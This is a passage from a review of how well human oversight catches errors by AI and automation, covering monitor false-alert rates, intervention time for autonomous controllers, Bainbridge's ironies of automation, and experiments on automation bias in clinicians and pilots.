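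In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants overrode 35.1% of wrong recommendations and failed to adopt 18.4% of correct ones. At those rates, human review would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong in more than about a third of cases.

### When people and AI make the same mistakes

An important objection to the simple model is that *c* depends on which cases the AI gets wrong. Suppose a doctor misdiagnoses 10% of patients when working alone. If her errors were independent of the AI's, she would be right about 90% of the patients it misdiagnosed. But a blurred scan is hard for both of them, so she might be wrong about most of those patients. Even careful checking would then correct few of the AI's errors.

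The ECG data fit this pattern. The clinicians' first reading was wrong in 67% of the cases the AI got wrong and 29% of those it got right. For the spinal X-rays, the figures were 22% and 21%, so the errors were almost independent, and this dataset had the largest gain from combining clinician and AI. Clinicians can improve on the AI without independent errors, though. The colorectal endoscopists shared many of the AI's errors and still outperformed it because they rarely overturned a correct output.

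Seeing the AI's answer can also change what people think. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two best answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right but did not rise significantly when it was wrong.

Advice can make a decision worse when people count the same evidence twice, a problem that Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. Suppose a blood test raises a doctor's estimate that a patient has a disease from 10% to 50%. An AI that has read the same blood test also points to the disease. If the doctor treats its output as new evidence of equal strength, she raises her estimate to 90%, although she has learned nothing new.

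In their model, the best arrangement depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has:

- With little overlap, the person and the AI together do best until the AI becomes good enough to do better alone.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person worse, so it is better to withhold its advice until it improves.
- With high overlap, advice is never the best option, and the choice is between the person alone and the AI alone.

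The AI alone eventually performs best in all three cases, but this is partly due to the model's assumption that people never get better at using the advice. A more useful result for hospitals is that a reviewer who has examined the patient can add more than one who looks at the same image as the AI.

### Monitoring: why most alerts can be false

When an event is rare, even a fairly accurate monitor raises mostly false alerts. If a monitor with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity checks 1,000 patients, of whom 2% are ill, it flags 16 of the 20 ill patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones. Its positive predictive value is therefore about 14%, with about six false alerts for each true one. For half of its alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, the monitor would need a specificity of about 98.4%.

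Many monitors calculate a risk score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more ill patients but also flags more healthy ones. For the same 1,000 patients, three settings might give these results:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Missed patients | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 97% | 12 | 29 | 8 | 29% |
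| Medium | 80% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 4 | 14% |
| Low | 95% | 75% | 19 | 245 | 1 | 7% |

Moving from high to medium finds four more patients but produces 69 more false alerts, or about 17 for each extra patient. Moving from medium to low finds another three, with 49 more false alerts for each. The extra alerts may be worthwhile if the response is a quick look at the patient, but not if it is a course of strong antibiotics.

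This comparison assumes that staff respond to every alert. If alarm fatigue instead led them to respond to 90% of alerts at the high threshold, 80% at the medium one and 50% at the low one, they would help an average of 10.8, 12.8 and 9.5 ill patients respectively. Staff would then help the fewest patients at the low threshold, even though it detects the most. These response rates are invented, and a hospital would have to measure its own.

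The example also assumes one check per patient. If a monitor checked every hour and each check had an independent 10% chance of a false alert, 92% of healthy patients would set off at least one false alert a day. The real figure would be lower because successive readings from one patient tend to be similar. Even so, a specificity measured on single checks can make a continuous monitor look much better than it is.

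The absence of an alert is also informative, but only if the monitor is working. In the medium setting, 886 patients produce no alert and four of them are ill, so a patient with no alert has about a 0.5% chance of being ill, compared with 2% for all patients. If a sensor cable has come loose, the absence of an alert gives no information about the patient, yet the screen may look the same. A monitor therefore needs a separate check that it is still receiving data and can still raise an alarm.

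### Autonomous control: is there time to step in?

When an autonomous controller makes a mistake, a person can prevent the harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

The time to act has to include the delay before the action takes effect. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes this limit for electricity grids, railways and air traffic. It defines the "Last Time To Decide" as the deadline minus the time the chosen action needs to take effect.

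Suppose an AI controller on a power grid makes a bad switching decision and overloads a line. In 20 minutes the line will be so hot that protective equipment disconnects it. The operator can relieve the line by changing the output of a power station, which takes eight minutes, so they must decide within 12 minutes of the mistake. An operator who takes one minute to notice the alarm and five to choose a remedy can prevent the disconnection with six minutes to spare.

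Suppose an AI system controls the fuel valves of a gas turbine, and a wrong command will push the turbine to a dangerous speed within three seconds. The operator needs two seconds to notice, four to decide and one to press the stop button. The operator would press it four seconds too late, and a better-placed button would save at most one second.

The turbine needs an automatic fallback, such as a separate device that measures its speed and cuts off the fuel. The device has to act within three seconds, and it shouldn't rely on the AI's own sensors or software, because they may be the source of the fault. The fallback also has to bring the system to a safe state. A turbine can usually be stopped, but an aircraft's fallback has to keep it flying.

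Engineers could also restrict what the AI may do. For example, they could limit how fast it can move the fuel valve, so that even the worst command takes 30 seconds to become dangerous. The operator's seven seconds would then be enough, although the turbine would respond more slowly in normal use. Restrictions on place or weather, by contrast, require the AI to detect when it is about to breach them. A driverless lorry limited to dry conditions has to recognise rain early enough to stop safely.

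Fixed times are a simplification. An operator who averages six minutes may take 15 during a busy night shift, so the slow responses matter more than the average. Some supervisors also cannot stop individual errors. Mussi and colleagues describe highly automated train rescheduling in which the system detects problems, decides and acts, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as delay thresholds. Those supervisors can correct a pattern of bad decisions, but another person or system has to deal with a dangerous decision as it happens.

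### Bainbridge's ironies

The time condition assumes that the person knows what to do. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation tends to remove the knowledge and practice the person needs for this. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers may see the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the job, but they leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The designers' own errors can also become a major source of trouble.

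One of those leftover tasks is taking over when something goes wrong. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic plant may have become an inexperienced one. Operators also usually have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which takes more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge also reported a concern that early automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

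Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In the power-grid example, the case that passed with six minutes to spare would fail if the operator needed 15 minutes to understand the situation.

The other leftover task is monitoring the automation. Bainbridge cited vigilance research that found even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect problems, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails. She thought operators might even need "alarms on alarms".

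Her deeper objection was that the computer may be there because it decides better than the operator, yet the operator must judge whether its decisions are acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates a related point, that unskilled monitors wouldn't know what they were looking at or for. AI may make the task harder, because an engineer can later check conventional automation's output against its written rules, whereas a learned model may have no readable rules.

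Automation can also hide a developing fault. If a pipe leaks slowly, a controller may open a valve further to keep the pressure steady, and the operator sees a normal reading until the valve is fully open. When the operator can first notice the leak, most of the time before it causes harm has passed. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to monitor the plant for unusual movements.

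Her remedies depended on how quickly things go wrong. If the operator has several minutes to work out what is happening, manual shutdown is workable. If a failure takes only seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant shouldn't be built. For cases in between, operators can practise a few responses until they are almost automatic. She also suggested short periods of manual control in each shift, or simulator training where that was impractical. But a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training must also cover general strategies. A plant that rarely needs its operators may therefore need to spend the most on training them.

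*Ironies of Automation* is a short conceptual paper, so it can't show how large these effects are. Its explanation of why they occur is still persuasive, particularly for autonomous control. The explanation applies less well to decision support, where a doctor who makes every diagnosis still gets some practice. But Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer help made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

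### Better routine performance, worse recovery

Later researchers turned part of this argument into a prediction called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that more automation should improve performance and reduce workload while it works, but make performance worse when it fails, because operators lose track of what the system is doing.

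Even if the effect is real, more automation can still be the safer choice. Suppose operators with modest automation make errors in 2% of routine situations and 20% of automation failures, while operators with more automation make errors in 1% and 60%. More automation then produces fewer errors overall if it fails in less than about 2.4% of situations. If errors during failures do ten times as much harm as routine ones, the limit drops to about 0.25%. An airline or power company would need to know the failure rate and the harm, and both are hard to estimate for rare failures.

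Researchers also dispute whether the lumberjack effect occurs in complex workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 studies in the main meta-analysis used participants who weren't students. They later reported no such trade-off in a nuclear control-room simulator. Wickens and colleagues reply that this wasn't a proper test, because a valve failed while the automated procedure system helping the operators kept working. Good automation could easily help people deal with a broken valve, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself stops helping or gives bad instructions. Their objection is sound, but evidence from real workplaces is still missing, and they accept that the question remains open.

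### Do levels of automation describe anything useful?

Such predictions require a way to rank systems by how automated they are. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels offer one, but critics argue that a single number leaves out what designers most need to know. Jamieson and Skraaning cite several airlines that wrote levels of automation into their policies and later dropped them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions separately and in different combinations, so there was no simple way to rank them. At a 2014 workshop for engineers who automate oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

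Kaliardos (2022), of the US Federal Aviation Administration, makes a similar case in *Enough Fluff*. Specialists who approve an aircraft design may examine hundreds of functions, and they don't use automation levels because the levels hide important details. He also discusses the six levels that the engineering body SAE defines for cars. Steering, speed control and responding to hazards can each operate normally or as a fallback. Each also involves a judgment about whether conditions are suitable, as well as separate decisions and actions. This rough breakdown gives 24 functional states, not counting the ways they can combine in one car.

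The phrase "on the loop" is also too broad. Kaliardos notes that supervisory control can cover almost anything between flying by hand and waiting for an alert, and many current aircraft would fit the description.

Slides on the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommend that the US military "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy" and develop a reference framework instead. Sheridan himself has doubts about making a science of dividing work between people and machines. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes him as saying that the design of large systems will remain mostly "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

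The distinction between approval and veto is useful despite these criticisms, but level 6 covers both a system that gives the operator 30 seconds to veto an action and one that gives 30 minutes. Assigning one of the three roles to a whole aircraft or hospital would be just as misleading. The roles work better for a single function, such as setting a fuel valve or reading a scan, where engineers can measure how often the AI is wrong, how often people correct it and how long they have to respond.

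## Experiments on people who receive AI advice

To measure how people treat AI advice, researchers give them cases with known answers and make some of the advice wrong. Radiologists might read 40 scans, each with a suggested diagnosis, without knowing that 12 of the suggestions are wrong. Researchers usually plant the errors because natural ones are too rare to study. If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, researchers would need about 10,000 decisions to see how doctors handle 100 of its errors.

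These experiments can supply two of the three quantities in the joint-error model: *c*, the share of wrong outputs that people correct, and *o*, the share of right outputs that they overturn. The AI's error rate, *e*, is often just whatever the researchers chose. The rest depends on the design:

| Design | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Each person decides, sees the advice, then decides again | *c*, *o* and unaided accuracy | Whether a second look without advice would have helped as much |
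| Everyone sees the advice from the start, and some of it is wrong | *c* and *o* | Unaided accuracy |
| Random groups work with and without advice | The average effect of having advice | *c* and *o*, unless the researchers separate right advice from wrong |
| Random groups get sound advice or partly wrong advice | The harm that the errors do | Whether the advice is better than none |

Unaided accuracy matters because some people who agree with wrong advice would have made the same mistake without it. In the randomised study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians talked to simulated patients while an AI suggested diagnoses. They followed wrong suggestions in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). The comparable figure for physicians without the AI was 19 of 47 (40%), and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

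### Automation bias in flight simulators and mammography

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students performed a simple simulated flight task that required them to watch several gauges, which were always correct. Half of the students also had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and told them what to do. The aid was usually right, but it sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes recommended an action that the gauges contradicted.

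When the aid failed to report a problem, its users responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for the students who had no aid. Researchers call this kind of mistake an error of omission. When the aid recommended the wrong action, its users took that action about 65% of the time, which is called an error of commission. Both count as automation bias, but a hospital or airline would have to detect them differently, because an error of commission leaves a record of bad advice that somebody followed, while an error of omission may leave no record.

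*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think through all the information they already have. This fits the students' results, since the correct reading was in front of them the whole time.

A related study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that airline pilots can also be misled, though perhaps less easily than students. Every pilot who received a false automated instruction to shut down an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would only have reduced the engine to idle.

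Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known medical experiment of this kind, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. In the table, the last column applies the joint-error model to the results:

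| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | AI error rate above which their review helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating for more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. Overall, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and only the very experienced group had a lower error rate, at about 29%. All three groups also gave the wrong rating for nearly a fifth or more of the mammograms with a *correct* suggestion, a result that gets much less attention than the automation bias. Some of these may be borderline cases on which radiologists commonly disagree.

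Part of the effect may have nothing to do with automation. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the physicians significantly less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI advice. A hospital that replaces its AI with a colleague's opinion may therefore have much the same problem, although a colleague is unlikely to repeat one mistake across thousands of patients.

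### Doctors and language models that are sometimes wrong

Doctors may find a language model's fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis harder to dismiss than a wrong number beside a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use conventional resources as well as ChatGPT-4o's recommendations.

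Half the physicians got ChatGPT's unmodified recommendations, and the other half got a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. Reading the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of the participants consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. Blinded reviewers scored each physician's reasoning, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with the unmodified advice and 73.3% with the altered advice, with an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. Accuracy on the top diagnosis alone was 90.5% and 76.1%, respectively, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

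These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases had sound advice. If the errors did no harm in those cases, the 18.3-point drop means a drop of about 37 points in the three altered cases. On that assumption, the physicians still found the right diagnosis in more than half of the altered cases, which is better than any group of radiologists did with the wrong mammogram ratings. But the physicians could look things up, and many may not have read the wrong recommendation. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether ChatGPT's help is worth the risk.

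In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied errors that a system made by itself. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines and textbooks, answers a question and displays the passages it used. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw CORA's answer and sources, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. There was no comparison group, so some of this gain could have come from thinking again.

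The published counts allow a fuller breakdown. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of those (*c* = 34%). CORA was right in the other 644, and the physicians finished with a wrong answer in 67 (*o* = 10%). They therefore made 128 errors with CORA's help, while CORA alone made 92. The 128 errors divide as follows:

- In 61 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and stayed wrong after seeing CORA's right answer.
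- In 44 decisions, the physician and CORA were both wrong from the start.
- In 17 decisions, the physician gave up a right answer after seeing CORA's wrong one.
- In six decisions, the physician gave up a right answer that CORA had also given.

Only the 17 are clear cases of automation bias. The physicians missed more than three times as many right answers by rejecting good advice as by following bad advice.

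### Good advice that people reject

Campagner and colleagues' seven clinical datasets, in which clinicians also decided before seeing the AI's output, make it possible to check whether this pattern is common. The counts show how often clinicians ignored good advice when they needed it, and how often bad advice talked them out of a correct diagnosis:

| Dataset | Wrong at first, AI right: still wrong at the end | Right at first, AI wrong: wrong at the end |
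|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 84% | 9% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 14% |
| Spinal X-rays | 19% | 10% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 63% | 15% |
| Endoscopy: inflammatory lesions | 66% | 15% |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 66% | 22% |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 23% | 36% |
| Dermatology questions (CORA) | 36% | 35% |

In six of the seven datasets from Campagner and colleagues, clinicians resisted good advice more often than they gave in to bad advice, and the difference was very large for knee scans. A hospital concerned only with automation bias might tell its radiologists to be more sceptical of the AI, which would be the wrong instruction for the people who read these knee scans.

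The most extreme figures warrant caution because the three studies with the lowest rates of ignoring good advice (X-ray, colorectal and dermatology) used real AI systems, while the other five used simulated AI. Perhaps real systems tend to be right about cases where a second look convinces the doctor, while a simulated system's correct answers are spread more arbitrarily across cases. This is only a guess, since the tasks also differ and there are only three real systems.

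Dermatologists also made little use of good advice in a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, cited in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. The 223 participants relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, but didn't rely much on either. In the vignette study itself, a small pilot with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. Specialists judging images in their own field are probably more confident in their own opinions. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that experts and people with more self-confidence were less likely to follow incorrect advice, and that people with negative attitudes to AI agreed with it less.

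In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the difference wasn't significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The physicians with access had to write their own prompts, so some may never have got good advice from the model, rather than getting it and ignoring it.

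In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%, first alone and then with AI support. They rarely followed the advice, switching to the AI's side of the threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments. Of those switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, so the advice did slightly more harm than good at this threshold. Time pressure didn't change how often pathologists showed automation bias by switching from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one (about 7% of assessments), but it seems to have made the resulting estimates worse.

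### When a person and an AI beat both

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

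On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). An organisation that cared only about the measured score would therefore have done better, on average, to use only the people or only the AI, whichever scored higher.

The result depended heavily on which party was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from a group that used the same design for different tasks:

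| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. People did little better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, so they had little basis for overruling the AI. This is a problem for oversight of a very strong AI, since the person checking it would be in the same position. Bainbridge similarly objected that operators can't judge a computer that decides better than they do.

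These averages may not apply to a hospital or control room. The participants included students and paid online workers as well as doctors, and the tasks ranged well beyond safety-critical work. The experiments also varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one application. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the analysis provides almost no evidence about alternatives such as giving the person and the AI separate parts of the task. Only three experiments fixed such a division in advance. The baseline is also slightly too demanding, because choosing the better of two measured scores favours whichever was improved by chance.

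Many of the experiments scored only overall accuracy, which counts a disastrous error the same as a trivial one. Vaccaro and colleagues consider it appropriate to compare people who receive AI advice with people working alone where the law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. AI advice looks good on that comparison, although they found signs that journals favour studies in which it helps.

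The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies, read them and extract the numbers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). The agents collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, which they describe as a sanity check. Still, the pattern matches that of the earlier analysis, which mainly covered older AI.

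An important objection is that most participants had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any condition with such feedback. Without it, people can judge when to overrule the AI only from what they already know.

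The human-AI combination performed slightly better than the better of the two alone when people received feedback (*g* = 0.12), and slightly worse when they did not (*g* = −0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study in the set randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. The objection is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it so far.

### Do the remedies work?

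Jacomuzzi, Alioto and Magni (2026), in *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, examined ten reviews of cognitive bias in work with AI and found little synthesis of tests of remedies. The individual experiments are more informative.

**Deciding before seeing the advice.** Having people commit to an answer first is meant to make them examine the case properly instead of just adopting the AI's view. Clinicians decided first in all of Campagner and colleagues' datasets. They abandoned relatively few correct diagnoses after bad advice, but they also stuck to their wrong ones. The radiologists in the mammography experiment saw the AI's suggestion from the start, and they were too ready to follow it when it was wrong. This contrast suggests that the order may matter, but the tasks and AI systems also differed.

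Direct comparisons of showing AI advice before and after people form their own opinion are less clear. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested both orders with clinicians. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but the trial didn't show that clinicians working with the AI did better than the AI alone.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* compared people who saw the advice immediately with people who decided first. The second group agreed with correct advice more often, counting the cases in which their own decision already matched the AI's. They at first seemed less likely to agree because the initial count left those cases out. There were too few cases of wrong advice to show which order better protected people against it.

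Deciding first does have the practical advantage of producing a record. A hospital that stores both the first and the final diagnosis can calculate *c* and *o* for its own staff once it knows the right answers.

Across the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, explaining the AI's output made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that came with an explanation, but the studies it compared also differed in other ways. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations didn't significantly protect the clinicians from this effect.

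The sources CORA displayed show why an explanation can mislead physicians. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians switched to the right answer 77% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, and 34% of the time if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought at least one did. A passage about the right disease can seem to support an answer without showing that it is correct. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the second comparison includes only 48 decisions, and that they did not experimentally vary whether the sources appeared to support CORA's answer.

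Berger and colleagues found that explanations were associated with better results mainly when people also got feedback. With both, the human and AI together tended to outperform whichever did better alone (*g* = 0.30), while with explanations but no feedback they did clearly worse (−0.31). This makes sense, because feedback lets people learn which explanations to trust. But only 24 results came from conditions with both, and the estimate is still compatible with no benefit.

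**Confidence displays.** The 2024 meta-analysis also found no significant effect from showing people the AI's confidence. A newer randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, did find a benefit. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians evaluated six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

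This is the most promising remedy here, but the trial may overstate its benefit because the errors were planted. The traffic light gave a second opinion, based on ratings from three other language models. Those models have a fair chance of spotting an error that researchers insert into an otherwise good recommendation. But when ChatGPT makes its own mistake, they may well make the same one, and the light would then be green for a wrong recommendation. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it doesn't show whether either would work alone.

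**Training and feedback.** All 44 physicians in the first Pakistani trial had taken the 20-hour course, and wrong advice still did considerable harm. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it clearly wasn't enough. Feedback during the work is the obvious alternative, but experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* suggest that it has limits too, because physicians struggled to learn from treatment outcomes that contradicted an AI's suggestions. In practice, outcomes would also arrive late or not at all. A radiologist who dismisses a suspicious spot may not hear about it until the patient's next scan, after reading thousands of other scans.

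### From the experiment to the workplace

Participants in these experiments know they are being tested, which may make them more careful than they would be at the end of a night shift. But no patient suffers if they are wrong, so they may take less care than they would at work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. For example, a doctor who has to sign the diagnosis might check the advice more thoroughly, or might follow it because rejecting it would be harder to defend.

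The advice is also wrong far more often than a hospital would normally tolerate. It was wrong 30% of the time in the main part of the mammography experiment and 50% of the time for the physicians who received planted errors. These high error rates exaggerate the total harm. If wrong advice lowers accuracy by 37 points in the cases it affects, an AI that is wrong in 1% of cases would lower overall accuracy by about 0.4 points. But frequent errors can also make people suspicious. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day with that AI would see roughly one error a week, after about a hundred correct answers, and might be much less likely to catch it. The *c* from an experiment could therefore be too high for ordinary work.

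Exposure is also short. The physicians in these trials saw six or 16 cases, hardly enough to learn how a system tends to behave, let alone to become bored with it. The cases are often simplified too. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, participants decided whether to give a treatment but had no information about the patient's history or other illnesses, which a doctor might use to catch an AI's mistake.

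Nearly all the recent experiments are medical, and the classic cockpit studies tested conventional automation in the 1990s. Pilots and grid operators work in teams, follow written procedures and often have only minutes to decide, so a value of *c* measured in a radiologist reading a single scan with no deadline could be much too high or much too low for them.

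## Experiments on people who watch automation or take over from it

A doctor who receives AI advice is already making a decision about a patient, but someone who supervises an autonomous controller may have nothing to do for hours and then a few seconds to respond correctly. A nurse or operator who relies on a monitor is in a similar position when the monitor fails to raise an alarm. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s, mostly with conventional automation or none, so the results below don't come from learned systems unless noted.

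### Long watches and busy operators

Mackworth (1948) wanted to know why British radar operators missed submarines late in their watch. He had people look at a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small jumps, one per second. Twelve times in each half-hour (about once every 150 jumps), at irregular intervals, the pointer made a double jump, and the person had to press a key.

People missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the next three, so most of the vigilance decrement came early. On these figures, cutting a two-hour watch to half an hour would help a good deal, but cutting it to 90 minutes would hardly help. Mackworth also found that performance declined much less when people alternated half-hours of watching and rest, or when someone told them after each signal whether they had caught it.

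Many faults in a power plant stay on the screen until somebody looks, unlike a double jump, which is gone in a second. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied a situation closer to the power plant's. Participants in a simulated flight task tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. When the automation missed one, the participant was supposed to notice and correct it.

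The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either 87.5% or about 56%, and switched between those two values every ten minutes for others. Participants with constant reliability caught about 33% of the malfunctions the automation missed, compared with about 82% for those with changing reliability. When watching the gauges was their only task, participants caught nearly all the malfunctions.

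Researchers call this complacency, which is slightly unfair because the participants had two other tasks to do. It differs from Mackworth's effect because the participants could easily see the fault if they looked. They had stopped looking because a machine was doing that job and the other tasks needed their hands. More rest breaks would do little to help. Having fewer competing tasks would help, but employers who have just bought automation usually want to give people more to do.

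The experiment's remedy is also hard to apply, because no hospital would make a heart monitor less reliable to keep its nurses alert. A hospital could instead insert artificial faults, as airports do when they project fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Real systems also fail far less often than the automation in this experiment, which missed at least one malfunction in eight. Operators who have gone a year without a failure may well check the automation even less than the participants did, but few laboratories can run an experiment long enough to test this.

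### Does more automation make recovery worse?

The main evidence for the lumberjack effect is a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014). The effect is a predicted trade-off in which automating more of the work improves routine performance but makes people worse at recovering when the automation fails. The meta-analysis covers 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it took over a later stage of the work (for example, choosing an action as well as analysing the situation) or did more within one stage.

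Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and checked whether performance followed the same order. They used Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that is +1 if performance always rose with automation, −1 if it always fell, and 0 if there was no relation.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Results of the individual experiments |
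|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 3 no relation, 1 worse |
| Performance after the automation stopped | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 3 little or no relation, 1 better |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no relation, 2 higher |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 worse, 4 no relation, 2 better |

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what the system is doing and what it will do next. Some of the experiments measured it directly with questions, and others inferred it from mistakes, such as following a bad recommendation.

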